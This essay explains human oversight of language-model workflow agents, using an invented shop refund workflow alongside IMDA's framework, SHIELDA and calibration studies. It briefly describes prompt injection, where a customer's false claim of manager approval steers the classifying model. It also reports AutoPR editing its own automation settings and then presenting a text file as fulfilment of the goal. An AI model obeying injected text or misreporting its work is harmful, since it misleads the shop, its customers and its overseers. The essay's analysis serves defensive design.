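# Human oversight of workflow agents: why scripted steps with language-model calls still need people

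## What a workflow agent is and where people enter it

A workflow agent is a program that works through a task in an order its designers coded in advance, calling a language model for some of the steps. Language models, such as Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. In a workflow agent, the model handles what ordinary code does badly, mostly reading free text and judging what sort of case it describes. Typical uses are office chores such as drafting replies to customers' emails, summarising incoming messages, or passing them to the right member of staff.

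Human oversight means people checking, correcting or stopping a workflow agent. The agent needs oversight even though it cannot choose its own steps, because the model can still misread a message and the designers cannot foresee every message that will arrive. So it matters which errors the fixed steps prevent and whether people catch the rest.

Workflow software is older than large language models (LLMs). Weber (2026) recounts in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that platforms for automating business processes already let trained staff assemble a process on screen from prefabricated blocks. Many vendors have since added blocks that call a language model. An event or a schedule typically starts the workflow, which then runs unattended.

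### Who chooses the next step

This section uses the distinction between workflows and agents from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a workflow, predefined code connects the models and tools. A tool is any function the system can call, such as a database query or a payment. In an agent, the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems".

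On that usage "workflow agent" is a slightly odd phrase, since Anthropic contrasts workflows with agents. Writers do not yet agree on what counts as an agent, though. Weber includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others include only systems that plan or use tools. For oversight, the distinction that matters is what chooses the next step. Code chooses it in a workflow agent, while in a model-directed agent the language model picks a tool, receives the result, and repeats the process until it determines that the task is complete or reaches a stopping condition. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide with nearly the same title, gives a pause for human review as one such condition.

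Weber points out that the process fixes how many times a workflow calls a model, whereas a coding agent has no fixed number of calls and the user sees only the final result. The designer of a workflow can therefore list every model call before the first run and decide where a person should check the work. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they offer predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

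Two of Anthropic's patterns are enough for most workflows. In one of them, prompt chaining, each model call works on the previous call's output. For example, one call writes the outline of a document, a check tests the outline against certain criteria, and another call writes the document. Anthropic calls the check between steps a "gate". This gate is code that might test whether a required field is present or whether an order number has the right number of digits. An approval gate is different because the workflow waits there for a person to accept, change or reject what comes next.

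In routing, a model or an older kind of classifier sorts the input into a category, and the code sends it down the path for that category. Anthropic's example is a customer service desk that separates general questions, refund requests and technical support, each with its own prompts and tools. Routing creates a branch point, a step after which the workflow continues along one of several paths, chosen either by a rule in the code or by a model's output. Anthropic recommends routing where the categories are distinct and the classification is accurate. These conditions matter a good deal because the code follows whatever label it receives.

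The line between workflows and model-directed agents is not always clear. Anthropic's list of workflows includes orchestrator-workers, a pattern in which a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and assigns them to other models. This pattern counts as a model-directed agent if the test is whether a model or the script chooses the next step.

Most agentic systems in enterprises combine deterministic rules with some autonomy, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework gives no count. Weber also finds mixed and nested designs common, but cautions that her 22 systems are illustrations and can't show how often they occur. One of her systems helps engineers choose manufacturing equipment. It looks like a free-form assistant to the user, but one part of it runs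 a fixed sequence of model calls, including one that checks the selection, and consults the user only when that check fails.

### Action space, autonomy and the level of human involvement

IMDA's framework provides two terms that distinguish things people often confuse. The framework is voluntary and non-binding, as Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* notes about the draft IMDA released in January 2026. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

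IMDA defines an agent's action space as the range of actions it can take, which depends on the tools it may use and its permissions on them. A system that can only read a database has a smaller action space than one that can also write to it. A system that can use a browser and a computer as a person would has a very large one.

Autonomy is how far an agent can decide how to act towards a goal. According to IMDA, it depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed standard operating procedure (SOP), an organisation's written instructions for a routine task, has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgment. A designer can put the SOP in the prompt and rely on the model to obey it, or build the sequence of steps into the workflow itself. IMDA considers the built-in sequence more robust, and an agent designed this way is a workflow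 agent.

An agent's action space and autonomy can vary separately. In IMDA's software engineering example, one agent may search and read any file to diagnose a fault but may not write anything, so it has a small action space and a fair amount of autonomy. Another may browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed SOP, so it has a much larger action space and much less autonomy.

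For the involvement of people, IMDA lists four levels:

- *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person reviews and approves every action.
- *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures. One of IMDA's examples is a payment above a preset amount.
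- *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. IMDA based its list directly on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA's list has no counterpart to the consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it leads the work.

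It is clearer to use "autonomy" for how far a system decides for itself how to reach its goal, and to treat human involvement separately. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to act without user involvement. Taken literally, that makes a rigid script with nobody watching it highly autonomous, although it decides almost nothing about what it does. IMDA's definition combines how tightly the agent is instructed with how much people are involved, so it can give conflicting answers for a workflow agent that follows very tight instructions with no human involvement.

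### An invented example: the refund workflow

The following workflow is invented. A shop uses it to answer customers who want their money back.

1. A model reads the customer's message and extracts the order number, the complaint and the request.
2. Code looks up the order.
3. A model sorts the case into one of three categories: refund due, more information needed, or not eligible.
4. For refunds due, code checks whether the sum exceeds 100 dollars.
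5. The workflow pays, asks a manager, writes back to the customer, or declines.

Suppose a customer writes that a 40-dollar kettle arrived with a cracked lid. In step 1 the model picks out the order number and the complaint, and in step 2 the code finds the order and its price. In step 3 the model returns "refund due". Because the price is less than 100 dollars, the workflow pays the refund without any employee seeing the case. If the customer had bought a 240-dollar coffee machine, the run would have stopped at step 5 until a manager answered.

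| Category from step 3 | Sum | What the workflow does | Who looks first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund due | 100 dollars or less | Pays | Nobody |
| Refund due | Over 100 dollars | Asks a manager | The manager |
| More information needed | Not checked | Writes back | Nobody |
| Not eligible | Not checked | Declines | Nobody |

The workflow branches after step 3, based on a model's reading of the case, and after step 4, based on a comparison of two numbers. Its action space is limited to reading orders, sending messages, putting requests to a manager and making payments. On IMDA's scale, large refunds fall under "Agent operates, human approves". Everything else falls under "Agent operates, human observes", provided that someone is observing.

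### Four jobs for people

"A human in the loop" can mean several kinds of work, which happen at different times and require different information. A person who does one well may be unable to do another.

Most people think of the human's job as approving actions. The manager sees a proposed 240-dollar refund before the money leaves, and accepts, changes or rejects it. IMDA recommends such checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour, and also lets users set their own limits. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Read literally, this would put a person on every path of the refund workflow, since each path ends in a payment or a message. But IMDA also concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. One compromise is to require approval only for refunds above a threshold, such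 as 100 dollars.

IMDA wants the approval request to be short and clear about the risk, without pages of raw logs, and suggests that approvers be required to write down a reason for high-risk actions. If no approver can be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. These measures don't guarantee that the approver examines the case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, is a particular danger when the system has usually been right. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem for the approver's role.

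Resolving an exception is harder to prepare for. An exception is an event in a run that the normal path does not cover, such as when the order system fails to respond, the message contains no order number, or the customer wants to swap the kettle for a cheaper one and receive the difference. Unlike the approving manager, the person who resolves an exception may have no proposal to judge, and must then work out what the case is before deciding what to do. The five steps do not provide for exceptions, but the designers can add a fallback, which is a path for runs in which a step fails or no other path applies. The simplest fallback is a queue that a clerk works through.

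Cases can also reach the clerk by escalation, when a rule or a low confidence score indicates that the workflow should not settle them. Weber describes commercial platforms that offer human checkpoints either on every run or only when the system flags a decision as critical or its confidence falls below a threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right. An edge case, a rare or unusual input that fits the categories badly, can fail to trigger escalation. The model in step 3 can classify the exchange request as "not eligible", and the run will continue normally.

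Weber observes that intermediate results go uninspected outside the checkpoints, so checking samples afterwards is a separate job. A supervisor might pull fifty finished cases a week and compare each decision with the customer's message and the shop's rules. The supervisor is mainly looking for silent errors, which are wrong outputs in valid form. "Not eligible" is one of the three permitted answers, so it passes every format check even when it is wrong, and the customer with the cracked kettle receives a polite refusal. The workflow raises no exception and sends no approval request. A sample drawn from all four outcomes can reveal such cases, though only after the decision has gone out. IMDA recommends logging each step of a workflow and auditing at regular intervals, and without the logs the supervisor would have little to examine.

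The remaining job is to repair the workflow itself, such as by rewording a prompt, adding a category for exchanges, moving the 100-dollar threshold or inserting a check. Whoever does this needs access to the code and must understand how the steps depend on one another, which the manager and the clerk may well lack. A manager who rejects twenty mistaken refunds stops those payments but leaves step 3 unchanged. A repair, even a mistaken one, affects every later run. IMDA therefore asks organisations to define what should trigger a review of changes, such as a new model version, a modified tool, a shift in the business, worsening performance or a new legal requirement. It would allow a lighter review for a refined prompt, while a model update may need a full review and a critical change affecting high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

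## What fixing the steps rules out, and what it leaves open

### The workflow as a graph

A graph of a workflow agent has a point for each step and an arrow wherever the code allows a move from one step to another. Each step has its own tools. In the refund workflow, step 2 can read the order database and do nothing else, and only step 5 can make a payment. A run follows the arrows from the customer's message to one of the endings.

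The arrows and the tool lists limit what the workflow can do, whatever the model returns. The refund workflow cannot pay before it has looked up the order, because no arrow leads from step 1 to step 5. It also cannot pay without first making the comparison with 100 dollars. It cannot delete an order, because no step has a tool for that.

*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Alibaba, describes a workflow that diagnoses Java programs that run out of memory. To find the cause, the workflow saves a copy of the program's memory. This briefly freezes the program, so the code blocks the step on any server that is still handling users' requests. Before the team added this rule, about six incidents a quarter involved a copy taken from a busy server. Afterwards there were none. These are the team's own operational figures, without a comparison group,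 but one would expect zero once code blocks the action.

Fixing the steps leaves far fewer sequences to test. A model-directed agent that makes five calls, and can pick any of eight tools each time, can produce 8^5 = 32,768 different sequences. The refund workflow has four paths: pay, ask a manager, write back for more information, or decline. A tester can try all four in an afternoon, but reading through 32,768 sequences is impractical.

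The count doesn't measure risk, though. A competent model would never use most of those sequences, and many of the others would be harmless, such as looking up the same order twice. Four paths is also unusually few. A workflow with ten yes-or-no branch points in a row has 2^10 = 1,024, and any repeatable step adds more. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the tools are. If a single step can run arbitrary code or operate a browser, it can do almost anything, so fixing the order of the steps rules out little.

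### Permitted actions with wrong values

Counting paths leaves out the values that the steps pass to one another. Suppose the customer with the cracked 40-dollar kettle also bought a 60-dollar toaster last month, and complains about the kettle by replying to the old email about the toaster. The message contains two order numbers. If the model in step 1 extracts the toaster's number, the code finds that order, the amount is below 100 dollars, and the workflow refunds 60 dollars for a toaster that works. The graph permits every step in this run, because it has the same "pay" arrow for the right order and the wrong one. IMDA lists calling the right tool with the wrong input among the risks of agents.

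Code can also limit the values, up to a point. A gate that counts the digits in the order number would let the toaster order through. So would one that checks whether the order belongs to the sender, although it would at least prevent a refund on a stranger's order. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 sets such limits for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each month's run, the human resources director sets which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses are eligible and how much it may transfer in total, and the hardware blocks anything outside those limits. An expense claim that the agent wrongly accepts would still go through if it fell within the limits.

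The wording of messages is also open if a model writes them. The "more information needed" path allows a message to the customer, in which the model could ask for a photograph of the lid or promise a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer. Fixed templates would prevent the false promise, but many customers would get poor answers.

The choice of branch is open too, since a wrong label from step 3 also leads to a permitted path.

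The limits also apply to only one run at a time. A customer who asks for three 90-dollar refunds in three separate messages can receive 270 dollars without a manager seeing any of the requests, unless the workflow adds up refunds per customer.

Qiu and colleagues had a version of this problem on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system plans trips under a set of rules. Their workflow satisfied 92.71% of the common-sense rules, such as ending the trip in the city where it began, but only 49.76% of the requirements that users stated themselves, such as a budget or a type of food. ATLAS, a Google system of cooperating models without such a script, satisfied 49.43% of them. Qiu and colleagues say they built the workflow mainly around the common-sense rules, and they expect that explicit checks on the users' requirements would close the gap. They may well be right, but the designers would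 have to write those checks, because code checks only the rules that someone has written into it.

### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

A designer could also write the refund procedure into a prompt: look up the order, classify the case, and never pay more than 100 dollars without asking a manager. A good model will usually comply. The prompt makes a forbidden payment less likely, but the model can still call the payment tool. If it follows the 100-dollar rule in 99.9% of the runs where the rule applies, it breaks the rule about ten times in 10,000 such runs. If code enforces the rule instead, by comparing the refund amount with the limit, the rule can be broken only if the code has a bug.

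The customer's message reaches the model as text, just as the instructions do, so a customer can try to influence the model by writing "the manager has already approved this". A comparison in code takes the price from the order database and compares it with 100, so the message can't affect the result. The code doesn't protect the earlier judgment in step 3, where the message may still lead the model to return "refund due".

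IMDA advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits for these reasons. They should block a tool or make it read-only instead of telling the agent not to use it. IMDA adds that prompt-based safeguards tend to vary between users, whereas an organisation can define a system-level safeguard once for everyone. Where a limit is not deterministic, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review to catch the failures. The choice therefore affects how much work people have to do, since they have to test a rule in code when it changes but keep checking whether the model obeyed a rule in a prompt.

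Qiu and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They wrote out every rule in their TravelPlanner workflow in plain English, put them into the prompts of three other systems, and ran all four on the same 100 tasks with the same model. Their workflow scored 37.2, and the best of the others scored 24.5.

This result supports the argument, but I would trust its direction more than its size.

The score is supposed to be the average share of rules that a plan satisfies. Based on the 92.71% and 49.76% from the full test, the workflow's score should be about 71, but the paper reports 37 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The workflow differed from the other systems both in where the rules were and in how it divided up the task.

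Code is not always the better place for a rule. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where fixed rules can't define the risk, and gives harmful content as an example. Code also applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a sound one. If a designer sets the approval threshold for refunds at 1,000 dollars instead of 100, the workflow will pay every 900-dollar refund without human approval.

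### How often the model steps go wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that the model in step 1 extracts the right details from 97% of messages and the model in step 3 picks the right category for 95%. If the errors are independent, so that misreading a message in step 1 doesn't change the chance of a wrong category in step 3, then both steps are right in 0.97 × 0.95 = 92.15% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, about 79 contain an error. Step 1 is wrong in 30 of them, and only step 3 is wrong in the other 49 or so.

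The two steps' errors are probably not independent, because a rambling message that mentions two orders is hard for both steps. If half of the 30 misread messages also get a wrong category, the number of cases with an error falls to 30 + 50 − 15 = 65. If all 30 do, it falls to 50. The highest possible number is 80, when no message has both errors, so assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case with these figures.

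The range is much wider for longer workflows. Ten steps that are each right 97% of the time give about 263 faulty cases in 1,000 if the errors are independent, and anywhere from 30 to 300 if they aren't.

How the designers measured the 95% also matters. If they tested step 3 only on messages that step 1 had read correctly, they can multiply the two figures without assuming independence. If they tested it on tidy messages they wrote themselves, neither figure is much of a guide to how the workflow will perform with real customers.

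Some errors do no harm, since the model may garble the complaint and still choose the right category. Others grow as later steps build on them. IMDA describes a made-up inventory figure that leads a supply chain system to order far too much stock, or too little. Qiu and colleagues present this compounding as a weakness of agents that reason in free text, but a workflow also passes each step's output to the next. Fixing the sequence of steps does not correct a wrong order number before it reaches the payment step.

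Checks between the steps can reduce unnoticed errors. Suppose that after step 1, code checks whether the order belongs to the sender, catches 20 of the 30 misreadings, and sends those cases to a clerk. Unnoticed errors fall from 78.5 to 58.5 in 1,000. If a second model call then reviews the category and catches 80% of the 48.5 wrong ones, it misses 9.7. With the 10 misreadings the code missed, about 20 errors remain.

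The 80% is optimistic if the reviewing model is the same as the first one or similar to it, since it will tend to get the same messages wrong. If it catches only 30%, 34 wrong categories get through and the total is 44. Correlated errors between steps 1 and 3 reduce the number of faulty cases, but correlated errors between a step and its check let more errors through. The checks also stop some good cases, such as a customer who writes from her husband's email address, which this arithmetic leaves out.

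### Why designers cannot list every exception

Every case so far has had a correct path, even if the model missed it, but some cases have none. Workflow researchers worked on this problem long before workflows included language models. In *Workflow Exception Patterns* (2006), Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede note that workflow systems generally rest on a model of all possible paths, which suits well-behaved cases but is less successful with unexpected events.

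They sort the exceptions that a system can detect into five groups: a task fails, a deadline passes, a person or a piece of data is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the process violates a constraint. The designer decides what happens to the task, what happens to the rest of the case, and whether to undo or compensate for the damage. In one of their examples, a warehouse worker misses the deadline for collecting an order's goods. The system gives the job to someone else, checks whether the order can still leave within 48 hours, and credits the customer's account with a small sum if it can't. With 15 options for the task, three for the case and three for the recovery, there are 135 combinations, though not all suit every kind of exception.

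Russell and colleagues state that their framework works only under two conditions. Designers can write handlers only for the types of exception they expect, and the framework assumes that the system detects an exception and its type as soon as it occurs. A missed deadline meets the second condition because a clock can detect it. A customer's request to swap a kettle for a cheaper one doesn't set off any signal, so a model has to identify the message as unusual.

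The anthropologist Lucy Suchman disputed the expectation that designers could get round the first condition by being more thorough. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) describes an accounting office with a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers. In outline, staff match the purchase order, delivery record and invoice, check them against one another, pay, and file the papers. Then a reminder arrived for an unpaid invoice covering items 6 and 7 of an order. The purchase order was missing. All eight items had been delivered, but the files showed payment only for items 3 and 8, and the supplier insisted that only items 6 and 7 were still unpaid.

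The clerk and her supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was the second page of two. The tax on it was too high for the one item listed, so the missing first page must have covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5. The supervisor told her to promise payment for items 6 and 7 and ask the supplier for the missing page. The seven steps include checking the sales tax on an invoice, but none covers missing papers or using the tax to work out what a lost page listed. A workflow that required complete papers would have delayed a payment that was due, and one that accepted the reminder without checking it would have paid without establishing whether the claim was legitimate.

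Suchman calls the attempt to complete such procedures "an endless task". She offers the case as suggestive, and a single episode can't show how often procedures fail to cover a situation. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) she argues more generally that plans made in advance are necessarily vague, because they have to leave room for circumstances nobody can foresee. This vagueness does little harm when a person carries out the plan and can fill in the details at the time, but code has to name the next step exactly.

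A language model can interpret odd messages that older software could not, so it may correctly identify that the customer wants an exchange. That does not solve the problem, because step 3 allows only three answers, and "exchange" is not one of them. The designer can let the model do something else in such cases, but then the workflow loses some of the guarantee that the arrows provided.

Letting the model direct its own work doesn't ensure success either. Qiu and colleagues compared their scripted design with a model-directed agent on simulated science experiments. Both systems failed on several kinds of task, including plant growth and genetics, that required discoveries a fixed procedure could not anticipate. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so newer models may do better.

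### Adding exceptions as new branches

Instead of trying to foresee every exception, designers could add a branch for each one as it turns up. Researchers have worked on this for decades. Russell and colleagues mention systems that search the logs of past runs for exceptions, and others that match a new exception to a similar old one. *Dynamic and Context-Aware Process Adaptation* (Adams, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2010) describes small handling processes, each for a certain type of exception in a certain context.

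The reply works well for exceptions that recur. Suppose 2% of the shop's messages are exceptions, of 200 different kinds, and each kind turns up once in 10,000 messages on average. Suppose also that someone notices every new kind and adds a correct branch straight away. The chance that a given kind has not appeared after 10,000 messages is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so about 74 kinds still have no branch. Exceptions without a branch then make up about 0.74% of messages, down from 2%. After 30,000 messages, their share is about 0.1%.

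Real shops will do worse than this because their products and rules change, creating new kinds of exception while the designers are still dealing with the old ones. Each new branch also adds paths to test and another category that the model can confuse with similar ones.

Agreeing on what a branch should do can be difficult. Qiu and colleagues report that more than 90% of 53 internal workflows passed their checks within five rounds of revision between a person and an AI assistant. Some of the rest had business rules that contradicted each other, and the owner of the rules had to resolve the contradictions before anyone could write the code. Passing meant that a workflow ran correctly on a simple test task and a reviewer approved it, which is weak evidence of how it would handle rare cases.

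The weakest assumption is that someone notices every new kind of exception. If step 3 filed an exchange request under "not eligible", the log shows an ordinary refusal, and a search for exceptions will miss it. Designers learn about such cases when a customer complains or a supervisor compares the decision with the original message. Adding exceptions to the workflow therefore still depends on human oversight to find them.

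A workflow that sends every unlisted case to a person doesn't need a complete list, but it must still recognise when a case isn't on the list. This is easy when the input carries a reliable label. Qiu and colleagues' workflow sorts an Android app's crashes by the type stated in the crash report. If it has no procedure for a type, it stops and reports that none exists. A customer's email carries no such label, so a model has to judge whether the message fits one of the listed cases.

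### The cases left for people

However well the designers do this, the cases that reach the clerk are the ones they could not automate. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him still leave him the tasks they can't think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. She adds that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, but notes that people who had collected data on this were reluctant to publish it.

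Written instructions don't solve the operator's problem, for the same reason they didn't solve the designer's. Bainbridge points out that instructions can't cover every possibility, so the organisation expects the operator to fill in the gaps. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

The comparison with a refund desk is imperfect because an operator at a chemical plant may have only minutes to act and needs manual skills that fade without practice, while a refund clerk can put off a difficult email for a few hours. But the clerk also needs knowledge that comes from handling cases. Someone who has processed thousands of ordinary refunds knows what customers usually mean, which products tend to break and when a manager makes an exception. If the workflow handles all the ordinary refunds, a new clerk sees only the unusual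 ones and has little to compare them with. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

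## What goes wrong at branch points

A clerk can settle only the cases that reach her. At least seven kinds of failure can occur around the branch point after step 3 of the refund workflow, and only one, an endless retry loop, is likely to raise an alarm.

### Seven failures in the refund workflow

The simplest failure is a wrong label. The model returns "not eligible" for the cracked kettle, and the shop refuses a refund it owes. Or a customer admits that he dropped the kettle, the model returns "refund due" anyway, and the shop pays 40 dollars it doesn't owe. Both errors are silent, but a customer who is wrongly refused may complain, while one who is wrongly paid almost certainly won't. A shop that learns about errors from complaints will therefore think the model is too strict. If it rewords the prompt to be more generous, complaints will fall while undeserved payments rise. A supervisor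 who samples paid cases as well as refused ones could notice the rise.

Sometimes no label fits, as with the request to swap the kettle for a cheaper one. Each permitted answer is wrong, since it leads to a full refund the customer didn't ask for, a refusal, or a question that won't help. The router in *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for a public-service assistant at mass gatherings, assigns each request one of 26 categories by finding the closest of about 520 example queries. Some example is always the closest, so even a request that resembles none of them gets a category. The design keeps the similarity score, so its developers could set a minimum. In the refund workflow, this error also triggers no warning, although a clerk who saw the message would spot the problem at once.

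A mixed request has the opposite problem, because two labels apply. Suppose a customer wants her money back for a cracked kettle and also for a toaster she has used for three years. The shop owes her only the first refund, but the workflow allows just one label per message. Whichever label the model picks, half of the message gets a wrong answer or none. The workflow reports no error, though the customer will probably write again. *KumbhDoot* uses a simple check for such requests, counting keywords from its subject areas and looking for conjunctions. This would catch "the kettle and the toaster", but might also flag "the lid is cracked and I'm annoyed".

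The model in step 3 can also choose the wrong branch because an earlier step gave it a wrong value. For example, a customer writes that he dropped the kettle and the lid cracked, and step 1 shortens this to "cracked lid". If step 3 works from the shortened version, "refund due" is the right label for what it received. A reviewer who sees only the extracted details and the label will agree with it. Someone has to open the original message to notice the error.

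A fallback can turn a visible failure into a silent one. Suppose the order database stops responding and step 2 fails. The error would normally alert an engineer, but the designer didn't want runs to stop, so she added a fallback that treats these cases as "more information needed". The customer then gets a request for the order number she has already given, and the log records a completed run. If the database is down all afternoon, everyone who writes in gets the same reply. An engineer could notice this if the log counted fallbacks separately from ordinary outcomes.

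Without a limit on retries, a run can go on forever. If the model returns "exchange", which isn't a permitted label, the code rejects it and calls the model again, but the same message and prompt tend to produce the same answer. An engineer will eventually notice the open case or the bill. A slower loop that spans several runs is harder to see. For example, if a customer has lost her order number, the workflow asks for it, she replies that she doesn't have it, and her reply starts a new run that asks again. Each run ends normally, so a supervisor will only notice the loop if the log groups runs by customer.

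Finally, a message can contain text meant to steer the model's choice, such as a false claim that someone has already approved the refund. If the trick works, the result is a silent error. A clerk would probably recognise the trick but never sees the message. Unlike the other failures, this one is deliberate. Someone who finds wording that works can reuse it and share it, so the error rate on ordinary mail is a poor guide to how often the trick will succeed.

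### The SHIELDA catalogue

In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected failures of this sort from published research. They found 1,761 candidate papers by searching academic databases and following citations, and kept the 55 that passed their filters and a quality check. From these they identified 36 types of exception, which they grouped by the part of the system that fails, such as the goal, memory, a tool or another agent, and by whether the failure arises while the agent plans, while it acts, or in either phase.

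The catalogue includes failures specific to agents that plan their own work as well as failures those agents share with fixed workflows. At least 13 of the 36 types can't occur in the refund workflow, because it doesn't keep memory between cases, make plans, work with other agents or click on screens. The catalogue also doesn't measure how often each type occurs, since it lists any type that appears in the literature.

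The list includes ambiguous requests, conflicting requests, injected text and errors that spread from one step to the next. In one example of a spreading error, an image recogniser labelled a tomato as an apple, and the agent planned its actions accordingly, without any error signal. Oddly, the list does not include a model choosing the wrong label from several permitted ones. The closest entry is a tool that runs normally but returns a wrong result, such as a calculator that gives 205 when the answer is 25.

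SHIELDA assigns each type of exception a handler that determines what to do about the failed step, the rest of the run and any damage to undo, as in Russell and colleagues' framework for older workflow systems. The paper lists 48 such combinations. When something fails, a classifier identifies the type of exception and a fixed table supplies the handler. If the handler doesn't work, the case goes to a person, another agent or a backup module.

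In 20 of the 48 handlers, the run continues. Some of these insert a default interpretation or a standard template, which is how the database failure in the refund workflow was hidden. The handlers can also miss wrong values that are in a valid format. For a tool that returns a wrong result, the paper's sample assignments check the output's format, and 205 would pass that check because it is a well-formed number. Elsewhere, Zhou and colleagues mention checks on meaning, including using a model to judge whether a result is plausible.

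The researchers tested SHIELDA on one staged case. They asked AutoPR, an open-source agent that proposes software changes on GitHub, to add a user as a reviewer and to note in a file that a review had been requested. As they had expected, AutoPR planned to edit its own automation settings, and GitHub rejected the change. Retrying would have failed every time. The rejected file's name made it possible to trace the failure to the original plan, and a new prompt that forbade edits to such files produced a plan that GitHub accepted. The researchers simulated SHIELDA's monitoring by reading the logs themselves, so the case illustrates the method but can't show how often it would work.

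It also depended on GitHub to report the problem. GitHub gave no such warning in the second run, where AutoPR created a text file asking the user for a review. Zhou and colleagues count this as fulfilling the original goal, but it looks a lot like a silent error. A text file doesn't add anyone as a reviewer, and the user didn't exist, since the researchers had invented the name for the test.

### A rule for sending cases to people

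A workflow can send a case to a person without waiting for an exception, whenever a mistake is likely enough to justify the effort of checking.

Let q be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision goes out, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is q × L. With a reviewer who always finds the right answer, the cost is c. Review is therefore worthwhile when

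q × L > c, or equivalently q > c / L.

*Odds Law* (2026) calls this Chow's rule, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop 80 dollars on average, including the cost of lost customers, and a review takes 4 dollars of a manager's time. The threshold is 4 / 80 = 5%. It drops to about 1.7% if a mistake would cost 240 dollars and rises to 20% if a mistake would cost 20 dollars.

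If step 3 is wrong in 5% of cases, as in the earlier illustration, the average case is exactly at the threshold. Over 1,000 cases, reviewing everything costs 4,000 dollars, and so does reviewing nothing, because it leaves 50 errors at 80 dollars each. The shop can save money only by telling risky cases from safe ones. Suppose 200 of the cases are hard, with a 20% chance of error, and the other 800 have a 1.25% chance. If the manager reviews only the hard ones, the reviews cost 800 dollars and the 10 remaining errors cost another 800, for a total of 1,600.

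The manager in this example also reviews 160 decisions that were already right. The equivalent in question answering is withholding an answer that would have been correct, which *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls "lost value". A designer who reports only that 98.75% of the unreviewed decisions were right leaves out these 160 reviews. To avoid this omission, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage, the share of cases a system answers by itself.

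The savings depend on sending the manager the right 200 cases. If those cases contain only 15 of the 50 errors, the total cost is 800 + 35 × 80 = 3,600 dollars, hardly better than with no review. Reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the savings further.

A manager isn't always the right person to ask. *RADE* (2026), which adds the cost of retries and of different classes of failure to the calculation, poses the question as "Which escalation should follow which uncertainty?" The workflow should ask the customer if the order number is unclear, wait if the database is down, and ask a manager if the shop's own policy is unclear.

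### How well models know when they are wrong

To apply the rule, the workflow needs an estimate of q for each case. The easiest way is to ask the model for its confidence and treat a stated 97% as a 3% chance of error, but this works only if the model is well calibrated.

A designer can choose a cutoff score even if a score of 97% doesn't mean that the answer is right 97% of the time. She can run the workflow on old cases with known answers and find the score below which more than 5% of decisions are wrong. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones.

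ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times and had them state a probability with each answer. They scored the models by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about what a model would get if it always claimed certainty and was wrong 37% of the time.

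Within each model family, the larger model of a generation did better. This matters at branch points because sorting messages seems easy enough to give to a small, cheap model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A workflow that sent messages to a person only when the model's stated confidence fell below a threshold would therefore send almost none.

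Some large models' stated confidence matches their accuracy much more closely at the top of the scale, where a threshold has to be reliable. On logical proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 12 to 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and larger gaps for the other models. When the models stated the highest confidence level, however, the gap was under one point for GPT-5.2 and five points for Opus 4.5, compared with 12 for Gemini.

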